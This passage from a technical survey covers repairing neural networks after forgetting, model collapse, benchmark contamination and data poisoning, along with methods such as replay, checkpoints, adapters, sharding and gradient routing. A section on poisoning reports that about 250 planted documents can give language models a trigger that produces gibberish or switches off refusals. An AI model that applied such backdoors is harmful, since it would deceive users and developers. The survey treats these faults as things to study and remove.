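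De Lange and colleagues tested networks after every training step. In one experiment, a network learned 100 classes of images in 20 groups while replaying a small store of earlier images. Its final accuracy averaged 32.9% across all the groups. But its lowest accuracy on each earlier group, after it had learned that group, averaged 0.5%. When they tested every 1,000 steps instead, they missed some of the worst drops, and this average low rose to 3.6%.

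The gap widened when the tasks were less alike. In a test with handwritten digits, each new task rotated the images further. Increasing the rotation from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final average accuracy by only 6.6 percentage points, while the average low point fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

De Lange and colleagues explain the drop by splitting the gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla L = \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}$$

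When training on the new task starts, the network has already solved the old one, so the old task's part of the gradient is close to zero. The first updates are therefore determined almost entirely by the new task, and they make the network worse at the old one. The replayed examples produce errors only after this damage, and these errors drive the recovery.

In the two-weight model, task A also gets worse before it gets better, even though tasks A and B don't conflict and replay is complete, with both tasks trained together at every step. Suppose the model starts with weights (1, 0) and trains on the sum of the two losses with a learning rate of 0.5. The answer to A is already right, so the first step responds only to B's error, and the answer to A drops from 1 to 0.82. It stays there for one more step, then climbs to 0.85, 0.88 and, after ten steps, 0.97. By then the answer to B has fallen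 from 0.6 to 0.03.

Elastic weight consolidation has a similar weakness, since its penalty has no gradient until the weights have moved. De Lange and colleagues found the gap with this method too. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) concludes that better replay alone cannot remove the gap, because the gap occurs even when the network trains on all the old data. It also occurs without a change of subject. In *Chunking* (2023), accuracy usually dropped suddenly when a network moved to a new batch of data from the same source, then settled somewhat below its earlier level.

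Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, but *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites a similar finding in the continual pretraining of language models. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) reports the same effect in agents that learn from rewards.

Because of this gap, the timing of any test for forgetting matters. With widely spaced tests, Zhou first placed the deepest forgetting at step 250, where the learned facts still led by 1.1 to 1.5 nats. More frequent tests showed that the lead fell to about 0.4 nats between steps 75 and 125. A developer who stops training at that point could mistake a temporary drop for a lasting loss. If the model is already in use and keeps learning, even a short drop can do harm.

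### Recovery before the material returns

A network can sometimes start recovering a document before training returns to it. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion weights, on 100 news articles in a fixed order. They trained it for ten steps on each article before moving to the next, and went through the sequence five times.

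During the second round, the loss on the first article rose as usual while the model trained on the others, but it peaked around the 60th article and then fell. By the time the model saw the first article again, it had recovered more than half of what it had lost. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery. When they shuffled the other articles in every round, the loss on the first article kept rising until the model trained on that article again.

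They measure the effect with a recovery score:

$$\text{RS} = \frac{l_{\max} - l_{\text{before}}}{l_{\max} - l_{\text{after}}}$$

The loss just after training on an article is $l_{\text{after}}$, its later peak is $l_{\max}$, and its value just before the article returns is $l_{\text{before}}$. If the loss rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and then falls to 1.5, the score is 1/2.

Because the shuffled runs used the same articles, general practice with news writing cannot explain the recovery. The model must have kept some information about the first article even when its loss on that article was highest. Larger models recovered more, with a sharp increase between 160 million and 410 million weights. Some image classifiers also recovered, so the effect isn't specific to language.

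The likely cause is that articles next to each other in the sequence come to have similar effects on the weights. Yang and colleagues reproduced the recovery in a small model with the loss

$$\ell_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert P x_i - w\rVert^2$$

$x_i$ stands for article $i$, $P$ is a matrix that changes slowly, and $w$ is a set of weights that adapts almost at once. After training on one article, $w$ equals that article's representation, $P x_i$. The next step moves the following article's representation towards $w$, and so closer to the previous article's representation. After several rounds, the representations form a circle in the order of training. As the model nears the end of the sequence, $w$ moves back towards the first article's representation and the loss on that article falls.

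This is of limited use for repair, because it takes several rounds in the same order and many steps on each article, while ordinary pretraining shuffles its documents and usually uses each one only once. But a fixed order may suit a system whose tasks recur in a regular cycle. Yang and colleagues measured Pythia-1B's loss on each article just before training on it, and the average was 1.03 with a fixed order and 1.51 with a shuffled one.

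### The costs of relearning

Relearning old material can damage what the network has learned since. Retraining the two-weight model on task A, for example, damaged its performance on task B. Hetherington and Seidenberg describe a similar conflict in a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 words. Twenty training trials on "pint" spoiled its pronunciation of "tint", and two more trials on "tint" repaired it. They report only the errors on "tint", so the repair may have spoiled "pint".

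Mixing old and new material prevents some forgetting, but the old text takes up training time. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, 50% replay raised the loss on German from 1.11 to 1.22, at least partly because the model saw half as much German. Smaller amounts of old text can improve performance on the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), mixing general web text into the final training stage had the same effect as having 1.87 times as much new data for following instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* suggests that preventing forgetting is easier and more efficient than relearning later, and Zhou's small savings in relearning arbitrary facts are consistent with this.

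Relearning also requires the old data or a good substitute. Many developers work with published models whose training text isn't available, and a company may have deleted its own data for legal reasons. The model can sometimes generate a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a network with 2 million weights learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Training on its own generated examples of the earlier tasks eliminated forgetting, and in a test with ordinary language, a model's own samples could replace real pretraining data. But a model can't write good examples of something it no longer produces, so the developer has to generate them before the new training causes forgetting, or from a checkpoint saved before then.

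## Repair by dilution with clean data

Dilution adds clean data to reduce the effect of bad data, whereas relearning restores material that a network lost. A developer can mix in the clean data before training or train the network on it afterwards, and the two approaches work differently.

Suppose a model has one weight, which is also its answer to one question. The right answer is 1, but some training examples give 2. Training on a mixture with 10% bad examples brings the weight to the average target, 1.1. Adding clean examples until only 1% are bad brings it to 1.01, so the error shrinks with the share of bad examples but doesn't reach zero while any remain. If the model has already trained on bad examples alone, its weight starts at 2. Each step on a clean example, at a learning rate of 0.5, then halves the error, and ten steps bring the answer to 1.001.

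Adding clean data afterwards works better here because the most recent training data influences the model most. The clean data makes the model forget the bad examples, but forgotten material is often hidden rather than erased. Real networks are also harder to clean than this one. Xing and colleagues found that a smaller share of junk posts did less harm, but clean data added afterwards repaired only part of the damage.

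### Models trained on their own output

Model collapse is a good test of mixing in real data, because researchers can control how much of it each generation of models receives. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare material, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. They attribute the main error to finite samples, which can miss rare events by chance. Further errors arise when models can't represent the data exactly or training doesn't find the best weights.

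Fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. The model then generated a continuation for every 64-token passage in the training set, the next model trained on those continuations, and the process was repeated for nine generations. When later generations received no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

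When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. But these runs trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the original text may not be the only reason the drop was small.

Shumailov and colleagues call the defects irreversible, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) states that recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed. Whether these claims are true depends on what data the repair may use.

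### A rare category that disappears

Suppose 1% of real sentences belong to some rare category, and a model learns by counting how often each category appears in 100 samples. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the samples belong to the rare category, in which case the model gives it a probability of zero. If each later model trains only on the previous one's output, none of them can learn the category.

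A category that survives the first round can be lost the same way in a later one. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a loop always ends with a single category, and that each category's chance of being the last one left equals its original frequency. The rare category, which starts at 1%, therefore disappears in 99% of runs.

If 10 of each generation's 100 samples are fresh real ones, the chance that at least one belongs to the lost category is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, in each generation, and 63% over ten generations. When one such sample appears, the model's estimate of the category's frequency returns to 1%. The next generation still has a 37% chance of losing the category, but later real samples can restore it.

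The loop had erased the category, so the model had to relearn it from the fresh samples. Old samples can't restore a category they never contained. A real language model rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, but a category it produces once in a million samples will also be missing from most training sets.

Measurements lose their variety in a similar way. Suppose each generation estimates the mean and variance of a bell curve from a fixed number of samples drawn from the previous curve. The variance shrinks towards zero, even though each estimate is right on average. To see why, suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but multiplying once by each factor leaves 75% of the variance, and multiplying ten times by each leaves about 6%. Ott (2025) proves in the master's thesis *Context Collapse* that,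 for simple models, collapse happens with probability 1 unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stay in use.

### Keeping the original data

Many early experiments on model collapse replaced each generation's data with the output of the latest model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that developers are more likely to keep old data and add new material. They tested an extreme version of this, a form of replay in which the original data stay in the training set, every generation adds synthetic data, and no new real data arrive.

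Their mathematical result concerns linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. The first model trains on $T$ real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model trains on these. After $n$ models, the expected squared error is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n, \qquad E_{\text{keep}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

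If each generation's answers replace the earlier data, the squared error grows without limit, but if the developer keeps all the data, it never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's squared error. When all the data is kept, the newest answers make up only $1/i$ of it by generation $i$, so their noise adds $1/i^2$ times the first model's squared error, and these additions have a finite sum.

Keeping everything also makes the dataset larger, which might explain the benefit by itself. A third scheme separates the two effects by replacing all the old data with a growing amount of new synthetic data. The noise from generation $i$ then adds $1/i$, and the total still grows without limit, though slowly. The table gives the errors for $\sigma^2 = 1$, $d = 10$ and $T = 111$:

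| Number of models | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The bound assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are independent of one another and have equal variance, and that each generation adds the same number of examples, at least $d + 2$. It also assumes that the model's answers are noisy but unbiased, which would not be true of a generator that consistently produces common phrases too often.

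In most experiments with neural networks, keeping the original data also prevented the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on short children's stories. When each new model trained only on the previous model's stories, the loss on unseen stories rose with each generation, and it rose faster when sampling favored likelier words. When the earlier stories stayed in the training data, the loss held steady or fell. The original stories were also synthetic, generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

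A network that generated faces did less well, as its error still rose when all the earlier data was kept, though much more slowly than when new data replaced it. The later faces varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. A network can therefore lose rare details even when its average error is modest.

### The cost of a fixed synthetic share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a gloomier conclusion. They studied what happens when the dataset grows but the share of synthetic data stays fixed, again starting with linear regression. For a large dataset, the error is roughly

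$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

$n$ is now the total number of examples, $p$ is the synthetic share, and $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic answers differ from the real ones, apart from noise. More data shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. In the one-weight model, the 10% of bad examples shifted the answer by 0.1, for a squared error of 0.01, and a larger mixture with the same proportions would have shifted it just as far.

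Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This follows from the formula, but a small synthetic share sets a low error floor, which matters mainly for large datasets. With $d = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = c^2 = 1$, a 1% share adds an error of 0.0001, which equals the first term only when the dataset reaches a million examples. A 10% share adds 0.01, which equals the first term at 10,000 examples.

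This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who reserve the word "collapse" for an error that grows without limit. Dohmatob and colleagues also use it for an error that levels off above the level that real data alone would give. Keeping the original data can stop the error from growing without limit but still leave it above that level.

Improvement levelled off in this way in networks that classified handwritten digits, and the effect faded only as the share of synthetic data approached zero. The evidence from language models is weaker. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on a mixture of stories and synthetic copies, the synthetic text slowed improvement. They expect improvement to level off eventually, but that prediction comes from the theory.

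They also tested whether a developer could keep the synthetic examples but give them less weight. In the regression model, the best weight for the synthetic examples approaches zero as the dataset grows, so the developer might as well discard them. Discarding them requires knowing which examples are synthetic.

The harm depends on the kind of synthetic text as well as its share. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes large-scale experiments with one round of synthetic data. Mixing rephrased versions of existing text with natural text did not necessarily harm performance, and rephrased text produced most of the benefits the study observed. Textbook-style passages written by a model often made performance worse, especially with small amounts of training data. In the formula, rephrased text probably has a lower $c^2$, because its content still comes from people.

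### When a mixture recovers the truth

Fresh real data can do more than limit the damage. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, worked out how the error changes in a model like the one in the rare-category example, which learns the probability of each category by counting. If generation $t$ trains on $n_t$ samples, of which a share $\alpha_t$ is expected to be fresh and real, then

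$$R_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\Big[(n_t-1)(1-\alpha_t)^2R_{t-1} + n_0R_0\Big]$$

$R_t$ is the expected squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and $R_0$ is this distance for the first model, which trained only on real samples. Real data reduce the first term in the brackets, which is error inherited from the previous model. The second term is new sampling error.

With 100 samples per generation, the error eventually settles at 100 times the first model's with no fresh data, 5 times with 10% fresh data, and 1.3 times with 50%. It never falls below the first model's error if the sample size is fixed. If a model has collapsed to 100 times the original error and later generations receive 10% fresh data, the same equation shows the error falling to about 16 times the original after ten generations and 6 times after twenty. Collapse is therefore reversible in this setting if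 fresh real data can be used for the repair.

If the share of real data stays above some fixed level and the number of samples keeps growing, the model's error relative to the true distribution falls to zero. The share can even shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough and the number of samples grows fast enough. For example, a share of $1/t$ works if the number of samples grows as $t^2$.

The recovery is inefficient, though. Suppose 10% of the data are fresh and the number of samples doubles every generation, starting from 100. The error first rises to 1.3 times its original value, then falls to 31% of that value after ten doublings. By then, a generation contains about 10,240 real samples. A new model trained on only those would have about 1% of the original error. Training on the mixture is therefore useful mainly when nobody can separate the real samples from the synthetic ones.

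Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that a new round of training without fresh data can't beat the best model that the original sample could have produced. Their proof covers convex losses, where training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Keeping the old data doesn't change this limit, because they add no new information. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes from a similar simple model that training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse, and that mixing in original data helps only if the developer carefully limits the amount of synthetic data.

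Bakshi and Chakraborty also trained a GPT-2-style model on film plots from Wikipedia. Its perplexity rose sharply when it trained only on its own output, and changed much less when the old data stayed in the training set. The model improved over time on one mixture that included fresh plots, but the paper is inconsistent about which mixture this was. It also describes one mixture as three quarters real in one sentence and one quarter real in the next. The experiment is therefore evidence that fresh text helps, but it doesn't show how much a language model needs.

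### Finding the synthetic text

Filtering out synthetic examples with a detector could raise the share of real data before training. Suppose 10% of the data are real, and the detector wrongly removes 10% of the real examples and keeps 10% of the synthetic ones. Out of 1,000 examples, 90 real and 90 synthetic ones remain. The real share rises from 10% to 50%, but the dataset shrinks by 82%.

Detection becomes harder as the generator improves. Bakshi and Chakraborty note that if a model's output matches the real distribution, no detector can do better than chance. Such output would do little harm, so the difficult cases are those where the text looks natural but lacks rare material.

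In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) screen whole collections of text by measuring their vocabulary, their rare phrases and how much the text's predictability varies between several language models. The method could rank collections by the severity of contamination. In a small fine-tuning test, however, the contaminated text caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so the test couldn't show whether removing it helps. The test did suggest that removing more text than was contaminated can do harm.

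### Leaked test items that fade and return

A developer who discovers bad data after training can't change the mixture, but can continue training on clean data. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested how well this removes leaked test items. They gave four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 billion to 4 billion weights, 25 billion tokens of continual pretraining each. In one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. A control version had no leaked questions.

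In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, scores jumped when the leaked questions appeared. The advantage over the control then gradually shrank to nearly zero by the end of training. An evaluator who tested the models then would have concluded that 23 billion clean tokens had removed the contamination.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' own training questions, which did not include the test questions. Some models learned from worked solutions and others through reinforcement learning. The contaminated models again outscored the uncontaminated ones, by more than 2 percentage points in all but one of the reported comparisons and by as much as 4 in the smallest model.

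The design resembles Deeb and Roger's test of unlearning. Both versions received the same clean practice, so general improvement in mathematics or coding can't explain the difference between them. The contaminated models must have kept something from the leaked questions that the clean pretraining had only made inaccessible. The margins of error reflect the limited number of test questions but not the variation between training runs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

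Sometimes more than memory of the answers returned. After training on worked solutions, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did slightly better on two benchmarks that had not leaked, GSMPlus and HumanEval. GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K questions, so memory of the originals might have helped. HumanEval is a separate set of programming tasks, so the gain there is better evidence of a general benefit.

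### When the number of bad documents matters

In the one-weight model, clean examples helped because they paired the same input as the poisoned examples with a different output. Clean examples don't counteract poison in this way when it takes effect only in the presence of a trigger, as happened in the earlier four-weight model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger training sets dilute such poison. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In the main comparison, every model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so larger models saw far more clean text. The poison was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

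The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so diluting them more than twentyfold had no clear effect. Souly and colleagues trained each combination of model, data and poison three times, for 72 models in total, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

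Larger models also learn more from each example, which might have offset some of the dilution. To check, the researchers trained models of a fixed size with different amounts of clean data and again found similar results. In separate fine-tuning experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to whether a trigger could switch off the model's refusals.

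The proportion of bad data can still matter. It affected the result in Xing and colleagues' study because the junk and control posts taught competing habits for the same kinds of question. Clean text teaches almost no competing response to a trigger phrase. Rare knowledge is similar to rare poison in that the absolute number of examples matters. The chance of seeing a 1% category at least once depends on the number of real samples, not on how much synthetic text surrounds them.

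Clean data had more effect when added after the poisoned data than when mixed in with it. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The response slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. It weakened at different rates for different versions of the attack, though all had worked almost perfectly at first, and the researchers had too few cases to explain why.

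They did not test whether the response survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. The leaked test items suggest that later training could bring a response back even after it has faded during clean pretraining. A developer who knows the trigger should therefore test for the response again after fine-tuning.

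## Isolation: keeping new training apart from old knowledge

Isolation is set up before any damage occurs, whereas relearning and dilution work on weights that later training has already changed. It confines new or suspect training to certain weights, or to separate copies of the model, which a developer can delete if something goes wrong. Deleting them can remove the effects of that training exactly, but it also removes everything else the model learned in those weights or copies.

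### Checkpoints and rollback

The simplest form of isolation is a saved copy of the model. A full checkpoint contains the weights and the optimizer's state, such as the running averages that Adam uses to adjust its steps. The weights alone are enough to restore the model's old answers, but a developer who wants to continue training exactly as before also needs the optimizer state.

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and discovers at step 10,000 that poisoned documents entered the data at step 4,300. The last clean checkpoint is from step 4,000. Loading it removes all effects of the poison, but also discards 6,000 steps of training on mostly good data. Repeating those steps without the poisoned documents takes as long as the first time. If nobody knows when the poisoned documents entered the data, the developer may have to go back much further.

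### Replaying the training record

Removing documents also changes how the remaining ones are grouped into batches, so the repeated run differs from the original in more than the missing documents. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a way to avoid this. During training, the program logs the order of the examples, the random seeds, the learning rates and the points at which the weights change. To delete examples later, it loads the last checkpoint from before they first appeared and repeats the rest of the run. Each deleted example leaves an empty slot that adds nothing to the loss, and every other example keeps its original place.

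Abdullah X tested this on models with 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights. In the largest test, the program deleted 1,013 randomly chosen examples out of 20,256. Every weight and the optimizer state matched those from a separate run with the same slots empty. The log took 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

This is strong evidence for a narrow claim. An exact match across 2.8 billion weights did not happen by chance, but the two runs shared most of their code, so a mistake in that code could have affected both. Every run used a single graphics processor, and the method has not yet been shown to work when many processors share the training. The log covered only further training of published models, so replay can't remove anything those models learned in their original pretraining. A deleted fact can also survive if another document states it.

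Nor does replay necessarily save time. In the largest test it took 3,136 seconds, and the original run took 3,183. The saving depends on where the deleted examples appeared, as the results for the smallest model show:

| Deleted examples | Position in the run | Share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Early | 100% |
| 203 | Middle | 80.3% |
| 203 | Late | 40.8% |
| 1,013 | Random | 100% |

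If $m$ deleted examples are scattered at random through a long run, the earliest one comes, on average, about $1/(m+1)$ of the way through. Even with a checkpoint just before it, the expected share to repeat is

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20.

Exact replay could also provide a control that many experiments on forgetting lacked. The replayed model has the same training history as the original, except that it was never trained on the deleted examples.

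### Blending with an earlier checkpoint

A full rollback discards all the new training. A developer who wants to keep some of it can average the old and new weights instead:

$$w_{\text{blend}} = (1-t)\,w_{\text{old}} + t\,w_{\text{new}}$$

Setting $t = 0$ restores the old model, and setting $t = 1$ leaves the new one unchanged. In the two-weight model, training on task B moved the weights from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). The halfway point, (0.82, −0.24), improves the answer to A from 0.64 to 0.82 but worsens the answer to B from 0 to 0.3. Elastic weight consolidation gave the same two answers when both springs were equally stiff. Blending cannot produce the weights (1, −0.75), which solve both tasks, because they are not on the line between the two checkpoints.

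In a large network, the loss may not change smoothly along this line. A blend can do worse than both models it came from, so the developer has to test several values of $t$.

Blending treats useful and harmful changes alike. Palit and colleagues edited OLMo 2 1B more selectively, removing only the largest pattern from each weight update.

Blending a tampered model with a clean one is a poor way to remove a planted fault. In the four-weight model, the attacker set the trigger weight to 5, so the model answered 6 instead of 1 to a code question with the trigger. Averaging the two models equally lowers the trigger weight to 2.5 and the answer to 3.5, which is still wrong. Only a full rollback restores the correct answer of 1.

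### Removable adapters

A developer can also freeze the old weights and put all the new learning into a small addition, called an adapter. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, each adapted weight matrix becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

The original $d \times k$ matrix $W$ stays fixed. Training changes only the adapter, which consists of a $d \times r$ matrix $B$ and an $r \times k$ matrix $A$ and so has $r(d+k)$ weights. A $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but with $r = 8$ its adapter has only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes about 4.2 million weights, less than 0.1% of the weights in a seven-billion-weight model.

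Deleting $A$ and $B$ restores the original model. Some developers add $BA$ to $W$ so that the model runs faster. They can undo this only if they keep a copy of either the original weights or the adapter.

An adapter leaves the old weights intact, but it can still disrupt old answers while it is active. Suppose the two-weight model keeps its weights at (1, 0) and learns task B through an addition of (−0.36, −0.48). With the addition switched on, the model answers B correctly but gives 0.64 for A, just as it does after ordinary training. Switching the addition off restores the original answer to A, but the model then no longer answers B correctly.

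Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, argues that whether a developer can undo a change depends on where the model stores it, and that better training methods can't alter this. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights and measured recovery with

$$\text{RF} = 1 - \frac{D(f_0 \,\|\, f_{\text{rec}})}{D(f_0 \,\|\, f_{\text{adapt}})}$$

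$D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities of two models. The original model is $f_0$, the model after further training is $f_{\text{adapt}}$, and the model after the attempted recovery is $f_{\text{rec}}$. If training causes a divergence of 2 and the recovery reduces it to 0.5, the score is 0.75.

Removing a separate module gave a score of 1, and models whose own weights had changed scored 0. Both results follow almost entirely from the design, which compared models that had a saved checkpoint with models that did not. A frozen base is itself a saved checkpoint, so removing the module leaves the original weights, which must give the original answers. The models that scored 0 had no checkpoint, and nothing restored their behaviour.

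The paper's recovery figures are also inconsistent. A second table lists recovery of 30% at 1.5 billion weights and 40% at 3 billion for the directly changed models, and it includes a 7-billion-weight model that is missing from the description of the experiment. Konduru is right that removing a module allows an exact rollback, but these results don't reliably show how much a developer could recover by other means.

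### Progressive networks

Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues proposed in 2016, give each new task its own network, called a column. The earlier columns stay frozen, and the new one receives their activations as extra inputs, so it can use what they learned without overwriting it.

The drawback is that each new column makes the network larger. Konduru describes this growth as linear, which is true of the columns, but the number of links between them grows faster. Three columns have three pairs to connect, while ten have 45. The developer also needs a way to tell which column should answer each question.

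Progressive networks were designed to prevent forgetting, and they allow only a limited kind of rollback. Removing the newest column doesn't harm the others, because none of them depends on it. But if the third of ten columns was trained on contaminated data, removing it changes the inputs to the seven later columns. Those seven may have learned to rely on its activations, including the faulty ones, and might all need retraining.

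### Sharded training

Sharded training divides the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no updates, which keeps the shards isolated, and they vote on each answer. Bourtoule and colleagues introduced the method in *Machine Unlearning*, a 2021 paper with the same title as the survey that describes relearn time.

Suppose a developer splits a million documents into 10 equal shards and trains a separate model on each. To remove one document, the developer discards the model trained on it and trains a new one on the other 99,999 documents in that shard. This takes about a tenth of the work of retraining on everything. No trace of the document remains, because the new model starts from random weights and the other nine were never trained on it.

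Bourtoule and colleagues save further time by dividing each shard into slices. A model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. Retraining can then start just before the slice that contained the deleted document. With $R$ slices, the expected cost, as a share of training one shard's model, is

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$$

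With 10 slices, an average of 70% of the shard's training must be repeated, so deleting one document takes about 7% of the computation of full retraining. Adding more slices helps little, because the average cannot fall below two thirds.

The advantage shrinks as deletion requests accumulate. If $K$ requests fall at random among $S$ shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K$$

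With 10 shards, this is 10% for one request, 65% for 10 and 96% for 30.

Each model also learns from less data. ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs include about 1,280 for each of 1,000 classes, so a model trained on a tenth of them sees only about 128 per class. In Bourtoule and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a single model had the right class among its top five answers for 92.9% of images, and splitting the data lowered that share by an average of 16 percentage points. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes reduced the loss to about 12 points. On easier tasks, the accuracy loss exceeded 5 points only with more than 20 shards.

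Those tests used image and shopping data, and language models may have an additional problem with rare facts. Suppose a question has eight possible answers, and only one document, seen by one of ten models, gives the right one. That model assigns the right answer a probability of 90%, and each of the other nine assigns it 12.5%, the same as chance. Averaging the ten models still ranks the right answer first, but lowers its probability to about 20%.

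Sharding might weaken poisoning attacks in the same way. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack, but 100 were not. Splitting 250 documents across 10 shards would put about 25 in each. If the model trained on each shard needs as many poisoned documents as the models in those experiments did, the attack would fail, although an attacker could plant ten times as many.

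### Gradient routing

Gradient routing separates knowledge within a single model by choosing which weights each training example can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed the method, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version with a simple rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

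For examples on a chosen subject, the mask is 1 for a set of removable weights and 0 for the rest. After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero. Cloud and colleagues instead block the gradient at certain activations as it passes back through the network. This is more disruptive because it also alters the gradients for weights further back.

If the developer can label all the examples on a subject, filtering them out before training is simpler than routing. Routing is more useful when some labels are missing. Suppose a model has one permanent weight and one removable weight, both starting at 0, and its answer to questions on the subject is their sum. The right answer is 1. Labelled examples train only the removable weight, which rises to 1. When an unlabelled example on the same subject then appears, the answer is already right, so there is no error and the permanent weight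 stays at 0. Deleting the removable weight therefore removes the knowledge. If the developer had filtered out the labelled examples instead, the unlabelled one would have trained the permanent weight.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Absorption is weaker if the unlabelled example comes first. Both weights then have the same gradient and rise to 0.5, so half the answer remains after the deletion.

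In their main unlearning test, they trained a 28-million-weight model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories about forests and trees. When labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, but it also harmed performance on other stories more. When every label was present, filtering resisted retraining best.

Deleting the part of a network assigned to one subject can also damage its other knowledge. In a test on a model with 700 million weights, researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to part of the network. Deleting that part raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on web text, and afterward retrained it on two examples of the biology text. The loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology text and 0.03 higher on web text, so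 the method left a deficit in the chosen subject, but only after fine-tuning had repaired the damage elsewhere.

Shilov and colleagues obtained cleaner results with a 64-million-weight model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They routed the Spanish to removable weights but left a fifth of it unlabelled. After they deleted those weights, the model did about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on less than 1% of the unlabelled tokens. In a second experiment, they removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. Relearning biology to the level of an unfiltered model took 350 steps, compared with 50 after RMU. Two filtered models took 325 and 350 steps.

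The filtered models are close to controls that were never trained on biology, though other articles could still have taught them some. The similar relearning times therefore suggest that deletion left little or no head start. But the routed model was slightly worse at general text, which might have slowed its relearning. An ordinary model could have reached the same loss on general text with about 5% less computation.

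*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested routing in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The main model has 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module adds 49.2 million weights. The separation is deliberately incomplete. Virology text, for example, always updates the virology module, but it also updates the shared weights half the time.

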